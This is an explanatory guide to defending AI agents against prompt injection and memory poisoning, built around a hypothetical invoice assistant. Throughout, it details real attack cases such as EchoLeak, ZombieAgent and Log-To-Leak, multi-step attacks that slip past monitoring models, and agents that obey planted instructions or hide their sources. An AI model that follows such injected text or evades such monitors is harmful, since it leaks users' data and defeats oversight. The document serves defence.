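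The software can also trust the wrong text. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents from three vendors in their default configurations. In workflows built on OpenAI's Codex, one stage could write to a shared workspace and the next would read the result as trusted context. In Anthropic's, the software approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default, a combination that leaked secrets. Meged concluded that the injected text only delivered the attack and that the flaws lay in how the software decided what to trust. An operator who moves authority checks out of the model therefore has to track each piece of text through every stage and make sure that no stage treats it as more trustworthy than its source.

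### A policy update by email

Suppose the attacker next sends the invoice assistant an email disguised as a policy update. According to the email, the company is dropping its confirmation step, so from this month the assistant should take suppliers' new bank details directly from their emails. A similar template in the Gray Swan competition, a formal document written as if it replaced the existing rules, worked in eight scenarios on five models.

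Cleaning the email removes nothing because it contains no role markers. The label correctly identifies it as an email. A well-trained model would not let an email change the operator's policy, and would probably pass the message to a person. But the model will sometimes fail to do this, and the attacker can try again with a reworded version.

The company's mail software can check whether the message came from the company's own mail system, and reject it if the sender's address is the company's but the message came from elsewhere. That stops an outsider who just types a colleague's name as the sender. An attacker who has broken into the colleague's mailbox will pass the check, because it only verifies which system sent the message, not whether the sender may set payment policy.

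So the operator takes the decision away from the assistant. The payment policy is in a settings file that the assistant has no tool to edit, and two named people in finance must both approve any change to it. Suppliers' account numbers are in a separate table. To pay an invoice, the assistant supplies only the supplier's reference and the amount, and the payment tool takes the account number from the table. Staff can change an entry only after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

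Even if a forged policy update fully convinces the assistant, the assistant now can't redirect a payment by itself. But it might tell a colleague that the policy has changed and ask them to update the table, and that request would come from a genuine company address. Staff need to know that a message from the assistant is never a reason to skip the phone call.

This arrangement causes some delay and confusion. A supplier that really has changed banks must wait for the call, and its invoices may go unpaid until then. Colleagues who used to email new rules to the assistant must have them added to the settings file, and some will forget and wonder why their emails had no effect. The software can reduce the confusion by forwarding any email that mentions payment policy to the two people who control the file.

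It also makes a successful forgery easier to notice. If the assistant asks a colleague for a change of bank details, or explains an action by citing a rule that isn't in the settings file, it has probably taken a forged instruction as real. Finance can search the logs for both signs and trace them to the email that caused them.

But the account table does not protect against a forged policy that tells the assistant to send copies of all contracts to the company's new auditor. The mail tool accepts any recipient and any attachment, so the model's judgement is still the only safeguard.

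## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Suppose the forged policy has worked, and the invoice assistant is about to email every contract to the company's supposed new auditor. Labels and training can't help, because the model has already accepted the instruction. The outcome depends on which files the assistant can open, which addresses it can write to, and what the mail tool checks before sending. Microsoft's guidance page *defend indirect prompt injection* recommends that developers expect some attacks to succeed and design for this situation from the start.

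### Three conditions for data theft

The "lethal trifecta", used earlier as a quick test of a system, also suggests a remedy. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. An agent without private data has nothing to steal, and one that reads no outside text never receives the attacker's instruction. An agent that cannot send data out may still obey the instruction and collect the data, but the attacker never receives it.

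Willison would rather remove a condition than filter out attacks. He calls a 95% detection rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts.

An agent's means of sending data out is usually the easiest condition to remove, since most agents are useless without private data or outside text. Willison lists 14 earlier cases in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. OpenAI now offers a setting called Lockdown Mode that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomes it because the limits don't depend on a model's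 judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief says the mode removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

Stopping a misled agent from leaking data is harder than it sounds, because any feature that makes a network request can send data out, including one that loads a picture.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal internal data by sending an employee one email, which Copilot would later retrieve while answering an ordinary question. They called the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it got past each defense.

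| What the attack had to do | Barrier | Why the barrier failed |
|---|---|---|
| Get the email into the context | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Make Copilot combine the email with internal data | None | Copilot put strangers' text and internal files into the same context |
| Put the data into a link in the answer | A filter that removes external links | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
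| Send the data without a click | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it |
| Hide where the answer came from | Copilot's references to its sources | The email asked the reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied |

The fourth step leaked the data without the user having to click a link. The attacker had made Copilot put the stolen data into an image's address, and a browser requests images as soon as it displays a page, so displaying the page sent the data. The browser would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's site, but this request went to Teams, which passed it on.

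Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, say that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link and embedded images from incoming external content, and that the patches reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some answers. The first change closes the route the researchers used. The second addresses the missing barrier in the table, which let text from outside the company direct what Copilot did with text from inside it. Ravia considers this the core of the problem. But Copilot can't leave out external messages when an employee asks whether a customer's latest email agrees with the contract, because it needs both to answer.

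Closing one route at a time has left others open. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also began with an email but needed the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. In May 2026, Willison reported a similar leak in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's inbox without approval because an internal recipient seemed safe, but when the user opened those messages, images in them could send data to an attacker.

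A barrier in the browser also can't stop a request sent from elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent visit an address containing data from the user's Gmail. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper treats it as a research finding, with no evidence of public victims.

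### Limits on destinations

An allowlist names the destinations an agent may contact, and software blocks everything else. Reddy and Gujral predict that such a list would stop the automatic leak in an attack like EchoLeak, but they did not test this. EchoLeak leaked data through an allowlisted address, so the prediction holds only if every permitted service is safe.

Other products have had the same problem. Salesforce's AgentForce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed requests to a public site where anyone can create a page that records them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own service for developers, so researchers gave the agent their own access key and had it upload the victim's files to their account. A list of allowed domains can be too coarse because, as in this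 last case, an attacker can have an account on a trusted company's server.

A useful limit therefore specifies who can receive the data. The mail tool should send only to a list of exact addresses from the company's records, since a rule that allows any address at a large email provider would let almost anyone receive the data. Someone has to maintain the list, and legitimate messages to new contacts have to wait until their addresses are added. The list also doesn't prevent harmful messages to permitted addresses, such as one that sends a supplier's prices to another supplier.

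### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for the current task. Microsoft's guidance recommends few, short-lived privileges, which the software removes after each use. For the invoice assistant, a temporary credential could enforce the earlier restriction to one supplier's records and expire when the assistant finishes with an email. The document store would then reject a request for every contract, even if the model had accepted a forged instruction to make it.

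The software has to choose these permissions before the model reads the email, or injected text could influence the choice. It can use the sender's verified address to choose them. This doesn't work for tasks that involve more than one supplier, such as comparing two quotes. Even when it works, least privilege only reduces the possible damage, because an agent that must be able to pay invoices can still pay the wrong one.

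Permissions also have to protect the data, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it. In an attack on Antigravity that Willison describes, the file-reading tools blocked access to a file containing passwords, but the model then printed it with a shell command.

A sandbox closes that gap for agents that run code. It is an isolated environment containing only the files and network connections the task requires, so there are no passwords for a command to print. Willison suggests that any credentials a coding agent must have should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. Someone has to set up the environment and copy in whatever each task needs. The invoice assistant could safely open attachments in a sandbox, but the sandbox can't contain a payment, because the payment tool has to reach the real bank.

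### Fixing the plan in advance

In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes its list of tool calls from the user's request, before it reads any outside text. The software then refuses calls that aren't on the list. If the plan is to read invoices, look up purchase orders, pay them and write a summary, a hidden instruction to email the contracts fails because that email isn't on the list.

Fixing the plan in advance protects the sequence of steps but not their parameters, the values that the agent fills in along the way. The instruction to treat tool results as data left the same gap. An agent that takes the account number from an email can follow every step of the plan and still pay the attacker. A fixed plan suits routine work better than open-ended tasks, in which the agent can't know its next step until it has read something.

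The plan is also only as trustworthy as the text the model reads while writing it. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) hid instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to decide which tools to use, and tested the attack against IPIGuard, a defence that works out the necessary tool calls and their dependencies in advance. The attack succeeded in 60.5% of runs with IPIGuard and 62.6% without a defence, probably because the attacker's call was already in the plan. With IPIGuard, task completion fell from 72.8% to 70.5%. The result is only weak evidence about hostile emails, which arrive after the planning, but it shows that an operator who relies on a fixed plan has to review the tool descriptions as carefully as the system prompt.

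### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a 2025 research design, builds on the fixed plan by also checking the values passed to each tool. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts values such as an invoice number. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against the operator's rules before each tool call.

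In simplified form, the software keeps two sets for every value $v$: its sources $S(v)$ and the people allowed to read it, $R(v)$. When the program combines $x$ and $y$ into a new value $z$, the software computes

$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

The result inherits all the sources of its parts, and only people who may read both parts may read it. The payment tool can then require that the account number's only source is the company's supplier table. The mail tool can require that every recipient is in $R$ for the message and its attachments. An account number copied from an email fails the first check, and sending the contracts to the supposed auditor fails the second. Neither check depends on recognising the attacker's wording.

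Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) introduced FIDES, a commercial version of the idea. FIDES labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and automatically carries those labels through tool calls. The invoice assistant would need more than two privacy levels, because it may send a supplier's contract to that supplier but not to its competitors.

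The main drawback is that labels spread. When a model summarises an email and a contract together, the software can't trace each word to its source, so it has to treat the whole summary as both untrusted and private. After a few such steps, the rules may block most useful actions or refer them to a person. Somebody also has to write the rules, and Willison points out that designs for application developers don't help people who connect ready-made tools themselves.

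Tracking values can also miss information revealed by the agent's choices. Claude's web tool would open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could exploit the permission to follow links by asking the agent to follow one link per letter of the user's name. No address contained private data, because the attacker had written all of them in advance. The site learned the name from the order in which the agent opened them. Each choice among 26 letters can carry about 4.7 bits ($\log_2 26$), so ten visits are enough to reveal a ten-letter name. Anthropic removed the permission to follow such links.

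To catch this with labels, the software would have to treat the choice of a link as private whenever private data might have influenced it, which would block a lot of ordinary browsing. A correct label also doesn't guarantee that the content is true. If a supplier bills for goods that never arrived, the software can record the source of the invoice correctly and still pay it.

### When every step looks reasonable

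Paul's attack worked through a series of ordinary page visits, and other attack chains also combine steps that look harmless on their own. A check that examines one tool call at a time may allow an agent to look up a contract, summarise its prices and email the summary to a known supplier, even though this sequence leaks the prices if they belong to a different supplier.

An attacker can also spread the steps over time, as in the delayed calendar attack from *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025). Brodt and colleagues explain how such a delay gets around a fixed plan. The component that reads the calendar returns the attacker's conditional instruction along with the appointments, and this text stays in the planner's context. The current plan doesn't change, but when the user later says thanks, the planner writes a new plan from a context that includes the instruction. Checking each turn separately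 would miss the attack, because the first turn contains no harmful action and in the second the agent appears to be responding to its user. To prevent this, the software would have to keep the calendar text labeled as untrusted across turns and exclude it from later planning.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of the problem in *ECLIPSE*. They built 120 harmful tasks, nearly all needing at least five tool calls, and compared ways of getting an agent to complete them. The ECLIPSE attack combines a plausible request with tool descriptions that each suggest the next step, so it never states the harmful goal in one place. If the agent strays from the sequence, the attack adds a correction to a tool's result.

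The defence was a language model that monitored the agent. With DeepSeek as the agent's model, a blunt instruction delivered in one piece succeeded 78.3% of the time without the monitor and 0.8% with it. ECLIPSE's success rate fell only from 96.7% to 69.2%. Against newer models with the monitor in place, ECLIPSE still succeeded 52.5% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.0% on Claude Sonnet 5. A defender who tested the monitor only with blunt instructions would have greatly overestimated how well it protected the agent.

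ECLIPSE succeeded 85.8% of the time against a screen for hostile input, and still succeeded 43.3% of the time against AgentDoG, which judges the agent's accumulated actions. But by the time a sequence of actions looks suspicious, some of them have already taken effect. SecAlign, the training method discussed earlier, cut the success rate to 0.8%, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the rate may have fallen simply because the trained model became worse at long tasks.

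These rates don't apply directly to the invoice assistant. In ECLIPSE, the attacker is the agent's own user and controls the descriptions and results of some tools, whereas a fraudulent supplier can only send email. Control of the tools accounts for most of the attack's success. With the monitor running, the request alone worked 27.5% of the time, and adding the altered descriptions raised that to 66.7%. An operator can remove much of this advantage by approving a fixed copy of each tool description and having the software reject later changes. The operator then has to review a tool again whenever its provider updates it.

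*Log-To-Leak* describes an attack with far fewer steps. The attacker runs a third-party tool server that the user has already connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A sentence in one tool's description makes the agent finish the user's task and then call a "logging" tool, which receives the user's request, the other service's response and the agent's answer. The extra call looks routine because much legitimate software keeps logs.

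Hu and colleagues tested this on 555 tasks with five servers and four models. In the 18 combinations of model and server that worked at all, the agent made the extra call between 62.6% and 100% of the time. In 16 of these, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. The user usually gets the expected result, so a test that measures only task completion would not detect the compromise.

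Detectors that read the descriptions did badly. One marked all 100 malicious descriptions as safe. Another caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, since harmless descriptions also include instructions on when to use a tool. Hu and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the task needs the tool call and whether the call carries data from one company's server to another's, but they did not test these controls. Value tracking should in principle block the transfer, because the logging tool's owner isn't among the permitted readers of the other server's response.

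Simple arithmetic is enough to detect some harmful combinations of actions. If a person reviews only payments above $10,000, an attacker can send five invoices for $9,000 each, and the agent can pay them all without review. A $10,000 limit on the supplier's weekly total would stop the second payment.

### Human approval or automatic checks

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, it can ask a person to approve it. Microsoft's guidance calls this the last line of defence. The approver can use knowledge that the software lacks, such as whether the company really has a new auditor. However, people who see too many requests stop reading them.

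In an experiment that Willison describes, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says that auto mode, which screens actions without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of those commands. It made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026.

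The company was evaluating its own product, and developers on a paid test may care less about the consequences than people working on their own systems, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Having the same people approve everything that passes the automatic check would probably add little. If the check and the people made mistakes independently, dangerous commands would get through 9.5% of the time (0.11 times 0.864) instead of 11%.

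In a separate test of prompt injection, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and attackers who adapt to the defence might do better. Willison wants independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could detect a software package that looks necessary for the task but steals data when the agent runs it. He prefers to run agents without access to anything an attacker could misuse.

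The experiment is evidence against having someone confirm every email and payment the invoice assistant makes. Fixed rules can handle the routine cases, leaving the finance staff a few decisions a week that require knowledge from outside the system. The approval screen should show facts the software takes directly from its records, such as the recipient, the attached files and the email that prompted the request. If the assistant writes the explanation itself, an attacker whose injection succeeds can make it write a reassuring one.

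### Three rules for the invoice assistant

The operator can now protect the assistant with three rules, all of which the tools enforce:

1. Bank details never come from an email. The payment tool reads them from the supplier table, as described in the previous section.
2. A supplier's documents go only to the address on file for that supplier. A person must approve any other message to an outsider. Everything the assistant sends, including its daily summary, is plain text without images or links.
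3. Payments against a purchase order can't exceed its value, and the review limit applies to each supplier's weekly total.

| Attack | Rule that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False bank details in an email, an attachment or the assistant's memory | 1 | A colleague changes the supplier table without making the phone call |
| A forged policy that sends all contracts to a new auditor | 2 | The person who reviews the message approves it |
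| Hidden images that leak data from the daily summary | 2 | The summary's text is false or incomplete |
| Several invoices that each stay below the review limit | 3 | The supplier bills for goods it never delivered, within the value of the order |

To enforce the second rule, the mail tool needs a record of which supplier each document belongs to. The simplest way to provide this is to give the assistant access to one supplier's folder at a time and have it attach original files. If it could write free text after reading several folders, it might copy one supplier's prices into a reply to another, and a check on the attachments would miss them. With this separation, the company gets much of the benefit of value tracking without building a system like CaMeL.

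The rules will inconvenience some honest people. A real auditor has to wait for someone to approve the message, and a supplier that sends many small invoices will often reach the weekly limit. Before choosing the limit, the operator can run the rule on last year's payments and count the reviews it would have caused. If there would have been 30 a day, the reviewers will soon be approving payments without checking them.

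An attacker who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can still get that supplier's contract, because the attacker now controls the address on file. But the attacker can steal only documents that the supplier was entitled to see, many of which are probably in the mailbox already.

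## Keeping injected instructions out of memory and shared data

The three rules limit what the invoice assistant can do with a false instruction, but they don't remove the instruction. Suppose an email mentions in passing that Northgate, one of the company's suppliers, now confirms changes of bank details through an online portal, so nobody needs to phone. The assistant saves this as a note. Weeks later the attacker, posing as Northgate, asks someone in finance to change its bank details in the supplier table. The employee asks the assistant how Northgate confirms such changes, gets the false rule, and changes the table without phoning. The payment tool then pays the account in the table, as the first rule requires.

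No single session contains the whole attack. The first shows an ordinary email and a routine note, and the last shows the assistant answering a colleague's question from its notes. A monitor that examines each session separately would probably flag neither.

### Two ways for stored text to return

Stored text returns either in every conversation or only when a search retrieves it, as with a poisoned email. ChatGPT's saved memories return in every conversation. Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that OpenAI gave the model a tool for saving notes, which the software adds to later conversations.

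Text planted in an agent's own memory is guaranteed to return only if the software loads the whole memory, although Brodt and colleagues say it always is. Many agents search their notes and load only the few that best match the current task. A false note in such a memory is loaded only when it is among the best matches, like a poisoned document in a searched folder. An attacker can make this more likely by writing the note in the vocabulary of the task it should affect. Operators need to know which design their agent uses to judge how often a false note will return.

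MITRE ATLAS groups these attacks under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers manipulating an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently. One subdivision, *Memory*, covers altering a model's memory so that the change carries over to future chat sessions. The other, *Thread*, covers malicious instructions that change the model's behaviour for the rest of one chat thread, which may run over several sessions. If an agent works in a shared Slack channel, one person's message can affect how it treats everyone else there. Neither subdivision describes an email that stays in a mailbox until a search finds it, so a team using them as a checklist should add that case.

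### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside text could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the full attack he submitted in June. When a user had ChatGPT's macOS app read a hostile page or document, the app saved an instruction to memory. From then on, in every chat, the app sent the attacker all the user's messages and its own replies by loading invisible images.

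OpenAI's fix in September 2024 blocked the images, but web pages could still write to memory, as Rehberger pointed out when he published the attack. A similar fix would not stop the Northgate note, which causes a loss without sending any data out.

In October he reported ZombAI, in which a stored instruction made ChatGPT fetch new orders from GitHub. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, some of those orders planted more false memories, including a new name for the user and an age of 102. Deleting the original instruction would not have removed these. The instruction also had ChatGPT keep a counter in memory that rose with each fetch. A memory entry that changes in every session, when the user has taught the assistant nothing new, is a sign of remote control.

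Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory and stop calling tools automatically once untrusted text is in the context. OpenAI had already partly separated web pages from memory by having another model, SearchGPT, do the browsing without access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes how a comment on a web page could defeat this separation by making SearchGPT print instructions, which ChatGPT followed because it treated all of SearchGPT's output as trusted. Tenable listed the flaw as unpatched in March 2025.

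By September 2025 OpenAI had added a stricter rule: a chat that used connectors, the links to services such as Gmail, could not also use memory. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, reports that the rule blocked memory only after a connector had been used, so ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. A file shared by the user could also make ChatGPT write to memory, and Radware used one to plant two rules there. Whenever the user sent a message, the first rule made ChatGPT look for an email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The second made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

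The first of these rules would let an attacker control the invoice assistant remotely through its inbox. The assistant can't browse the web, but it reads email all day, so once the rule was stored, the attacker could email it new instructions at any time.

Radware dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December 2025 but doesn't say what changed. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links that come from emails, which again limits how data can leave. Radware had also used planted memories to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Restricting links would not prevent that, so users can't safely assume that a shared file can no longer write to ChatGPT's memory.

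### Copilot after Reprompt

Reprompt, the session-long attack on the personal version of Microsoft Copilot, began with one click on a link. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the attacker's server based each new request on Copilot's previous answer, and kept sending requests after the user closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data applied only to the first web request, so later ones got through. Inspecting the original link wouldn't have shown the attacker's goal, because the real instructions came later.

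According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. Business customers on Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. The patch didn't end this type of attack. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) includes a route into Copilot's permanent memory. When a user asked for a summary of a hostile web page, Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's instruction.

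Entries in that memory had no expiry date and survived a changed password, a revoked session and a re-enrolled device, the steps a security team normally takes after a compromise. Microsoft patched the flaws on 18 August, about eight months after the report, and Varonis saw no sign that criminals had used them. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that the attack affected only the personal version of Copilot, and that clearing a planted entry requires manually reviewing and resetting Copilot's memory. Varonis doesn't say that the patch removed existing entries, so anyone who summarised untrusted pages before the patch still has reason to check that memory.

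### Spread from one assistant to another

Stored text can also reach other people's assistants. The Morris II worm of 2024 relied on email assistants that store incoming messages and search them while drafting new ones, and it made them copy the hostile text into their replies. The researchers tested this on 2,000 publicly available emails from 20 Enron employees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The test was controlled, and the worm did not spread through public email.

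*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack with a different model, Falcon3, released in December 2024, and found that it still worked.

Whether such a worm grows depends on how many vulnerable assistants each infected one writes to. Let $m$ be the number of messages it sends while infected, and $a$ the share that reach a vulnerable assistant. If one in five of those succeeds, each infected assistant infects on average

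$$R = 0.2\,m\,a$$

others, and the worm spreads when $R$ is above 1. If a tenth of recipients have a vulnerable assistant, that takes more than 50 messages. A busy accounts mailbox may send that many in a day or two. The formula is only a rough guide, since real assistants differ from the ones in the test, but it shows why removing stored text quickly helps even when some of it gets in, because a shorter infection means a smaller $m$.

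The Morris II researchers also built a detector that looks for outgoing text that closely resembles incoming text. It caught every attack in their test and flagged 1.5% of legitimate messages. An assistant that sends 200 emails a day would trigger about three false alarms daily, most of them easy to check. But an attacker can spread an attack without making the assistant copy anything. In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT sent the attacker a list of addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's own server then emailed the hostile text to each of them. Brodt and colleagues list this as self-replication, but a copy detector would miss it because the assistant's output never contained the hostile text. Limiting whom the assistant can send data to would stop it.

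### How often false memories take hold

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack very close to the invoice case. In their main example, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. They ran 16 scenarios with emails and calendar invitations on five memory systems and four fairly small models. The agents saved the false information about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

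Ordinary injection detectors were little help. DataFilter caught none of the messages. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages written as commands but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. This is consistent with detectors learning to recognise an authoritative tone. The Northgate email has no such tone, and a filter can't identify it as false without information about how Northgate really confirms its bank details.

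How an agent uses its memories made some difference. ExpeL, which stores examples of past work instead of facts, acted on the false information least often, between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model. That alone is not a good reason to choose it, because a standard prompt injection worked on it 92% of the time.

Torres and colleagues also tested a defence with a check before each memory is saved and an optional second check when the agent retrieves it. The check before saving comes in three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each candidate between 0 and 1 for future usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, the riskiness of its type $t$ and how trustworthy its origin is, $o$. Ordinary code then computes

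$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

and admits the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

The formula has a gap that matters for payments. Contact information gets a type score of only 0.1, so a false phone number in an untrusted email, where $o$ is 0.2, has a $V$ of 0.08. A false workflow rule, such as the Northgate rule, has a type score of 0.7 and a $V$ of 0.56, just below the limit. If the model also rates the entry essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 and the software saves it, however unreliable it looks. In the tests, this level let through at least 70% of the false entries on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

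The strictest level rejects anything that the scoring model flags as possibly changing the agent's behaviour. It admitted 15% of false entries on average with three of the models, but 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't apply the longer checklist reliably. Adding the second check cut the whole attack's success rate to below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. A score for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by only 0.01 to 0.04. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

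Other work from 2026 suggests that attackers who adapt would do better. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark from July, found that checks made before saving lose much of their effect when the attack is spread over several entries or stays inactive until a particular context arises. For example, one note could give the address of Northgate's portal, and another could say that the company accepts portal confirmations in place of calls. In an unrelated paper from May with the same short title, *MemPoison* (2026), false entries got into the memory of agents that save only selected information. That paper recommends controlling both what an agent saves and how it uses what it retrieves.

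Stricter scoring is also hard to calibrate. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that, in agents handling medical records, a badly set trust threshold either blocked every entry or missed the subtle attacks. The paper also points out that an often-quoted earlier result, in which over 95% of injections reached memory and 70% of attacks succeeded, came from idealised conditions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving a lot helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

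### Choosing what the assistant may remember

Filters are bad at catching politely worded falsehoods, so it makes more sense to judge information by its source than by its wording. The available measures differ mainly in how much useful memory the agent loses.

| Measure | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic saving once outside text is in the context | Staff have to enter useful notes themselves | New entries from sessions in which the agent read outside text |
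| A person approves each entry | Interruptions | People approve almost everything within seconds |
| A recorded origin and expiry date | Changes to the memory software, and true notes lapse | Entries with no origin, or with a date that keeps moving |
| Separate stores | More complicated searches, and less help with tasks that span suppliers | A note about one supplier appears in work for another |
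| Filters on saving and on retrieval | Extra model calls, and some true notes lost | Staff have to repeat things, or the filter rejects nothing for weeks |
| Periodic resets | The assistant forgets everything it learned | A deleted note comes back |

The rule against automatic saving must also cover indirect influence. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) counts anything that can affect what an agent decides to store as a way into its memory. Refusing notes copied from an email isn't enough, because the email may also lead the model to write a note in its own words. Once the agent has read an email, the software should turn off the memory tool for the rest of the session. ZombieAgent shows that the software should also check the reverse order, so that an agent that has loaded a note of doubtful origin can't then read email with full permissions.

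A person who approves entries needs to see the exact text and the email it came from. Most developers in the Claude Code experiment let a dangerous command through, and a harmless-looking note about a supplier is harder to spot. Approval therefore works best for the few notes that would change how the assistant deals with a supplier.

The software, rather than the model, should record each entry's origin, because an attacker who has fooled the model can make it record a false origin. When the agent merges two notes, the new note should inherit both origins and the earlier expiry date. Otherwise an attacker could keep an entry from expiring by having the agent rewrite it. The counter in the ZombAI attack, for instance, would have renewed the date at every fetch. With a 30-day expiry, a false rule about a supplier that bills monthly would affect only one or two invoices. Staff would also have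 to re-enter each true rule every month, so the operator might let staff entries last longer than those from email.

Separate stores keep a falsehood from spreading and make it clear which text has authority. The invoice assistant's payment policy is already in a settings file that the assistant can't edit. Notes about each supplier can go in their own store, which the software opens only while the assistant is working on that supplier. Dual-stream retrieval, a similar arrangement for documents, searches approved instructions and general material separately. Brodt and colleagues rate it as hard to install but nearly invisible to users. It offers only partial protection, because an agent can still follow a malicious passage from the general material.

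Resets limit how long a planted memory can last, but they don't remove its source. If the Northgate email is still in the mailbox after a nightly reset, the assistant may read it again the next day and write the same note.

The strictest option, forbidding automatic saving in any session that reads outside email, is practical for the invoice assistant. Nearly all of its sessions do, so it could save almost nothing by itself. The software can still record facts taken directly from the company's systems, such as when an invoice arrived and when the company paid it. Someone in finance enters anything else about a supplier through a short form. The assistant would no longer record by itself that a supplier prefers PDF invoices, which seems a small loss. A personal assistant that is supposed to learn its user's habits would lose far more, and its operator would have to rely on approval, expiry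 and filters.

### Removing a false supplier rule

Suppose the company had left automatic memory on. In early April, the real Northgate calls to ask why it hasn't been paid. Someone finds the note about the portal in the assistant's memory and deletes it, but by then the false rule exists in several other places.

| What remains | How the false rule returns |
|---|---|
| The original email in the mailbox | A search retrieves it, and the assistant saves a new note |
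| A monthly summary that combined all notes about Northgate | The assistant reads the summary in place of the deleted note |
| A guide for new staff that the assistant drafted and someone filed | The assistant finds it among the internal documents, where it looks like company policy |
| The changed account number in the supplier table | The payment tool pays the attacker again |

The summary is the easiest to overlook. Some of the memory systems that Torres and colleagues tested add details from new entries to old ones, so a falsehood can end up in an otherwise correct entry that predates the attack. A search for recent entries would miss it unless the software also records when each entry last changed.

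The company should first stop the assistant from saving anything, hold payments to suppliers whose details have changed, and copy the whole memory for the investigation. It then needs to find the earliest suspect source, here the email from early March, and move it where the assistant can't search. If the company deleted the note first, the assistant could recreate it from the email.

Next, the investigator traces what the suspect email affected. They start a list with the email and add everything the assistant wrote or changed in any session whose context included it. They repeat this step for each item added until a pass adds nothing new. The list will contain harmless items, because the assistant may have written ten true notes in a session that loaded the false one. It must also include any outgoing email that repeated the rule and anything people did based on the assistant's answers,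 such as the change to the supplier table.

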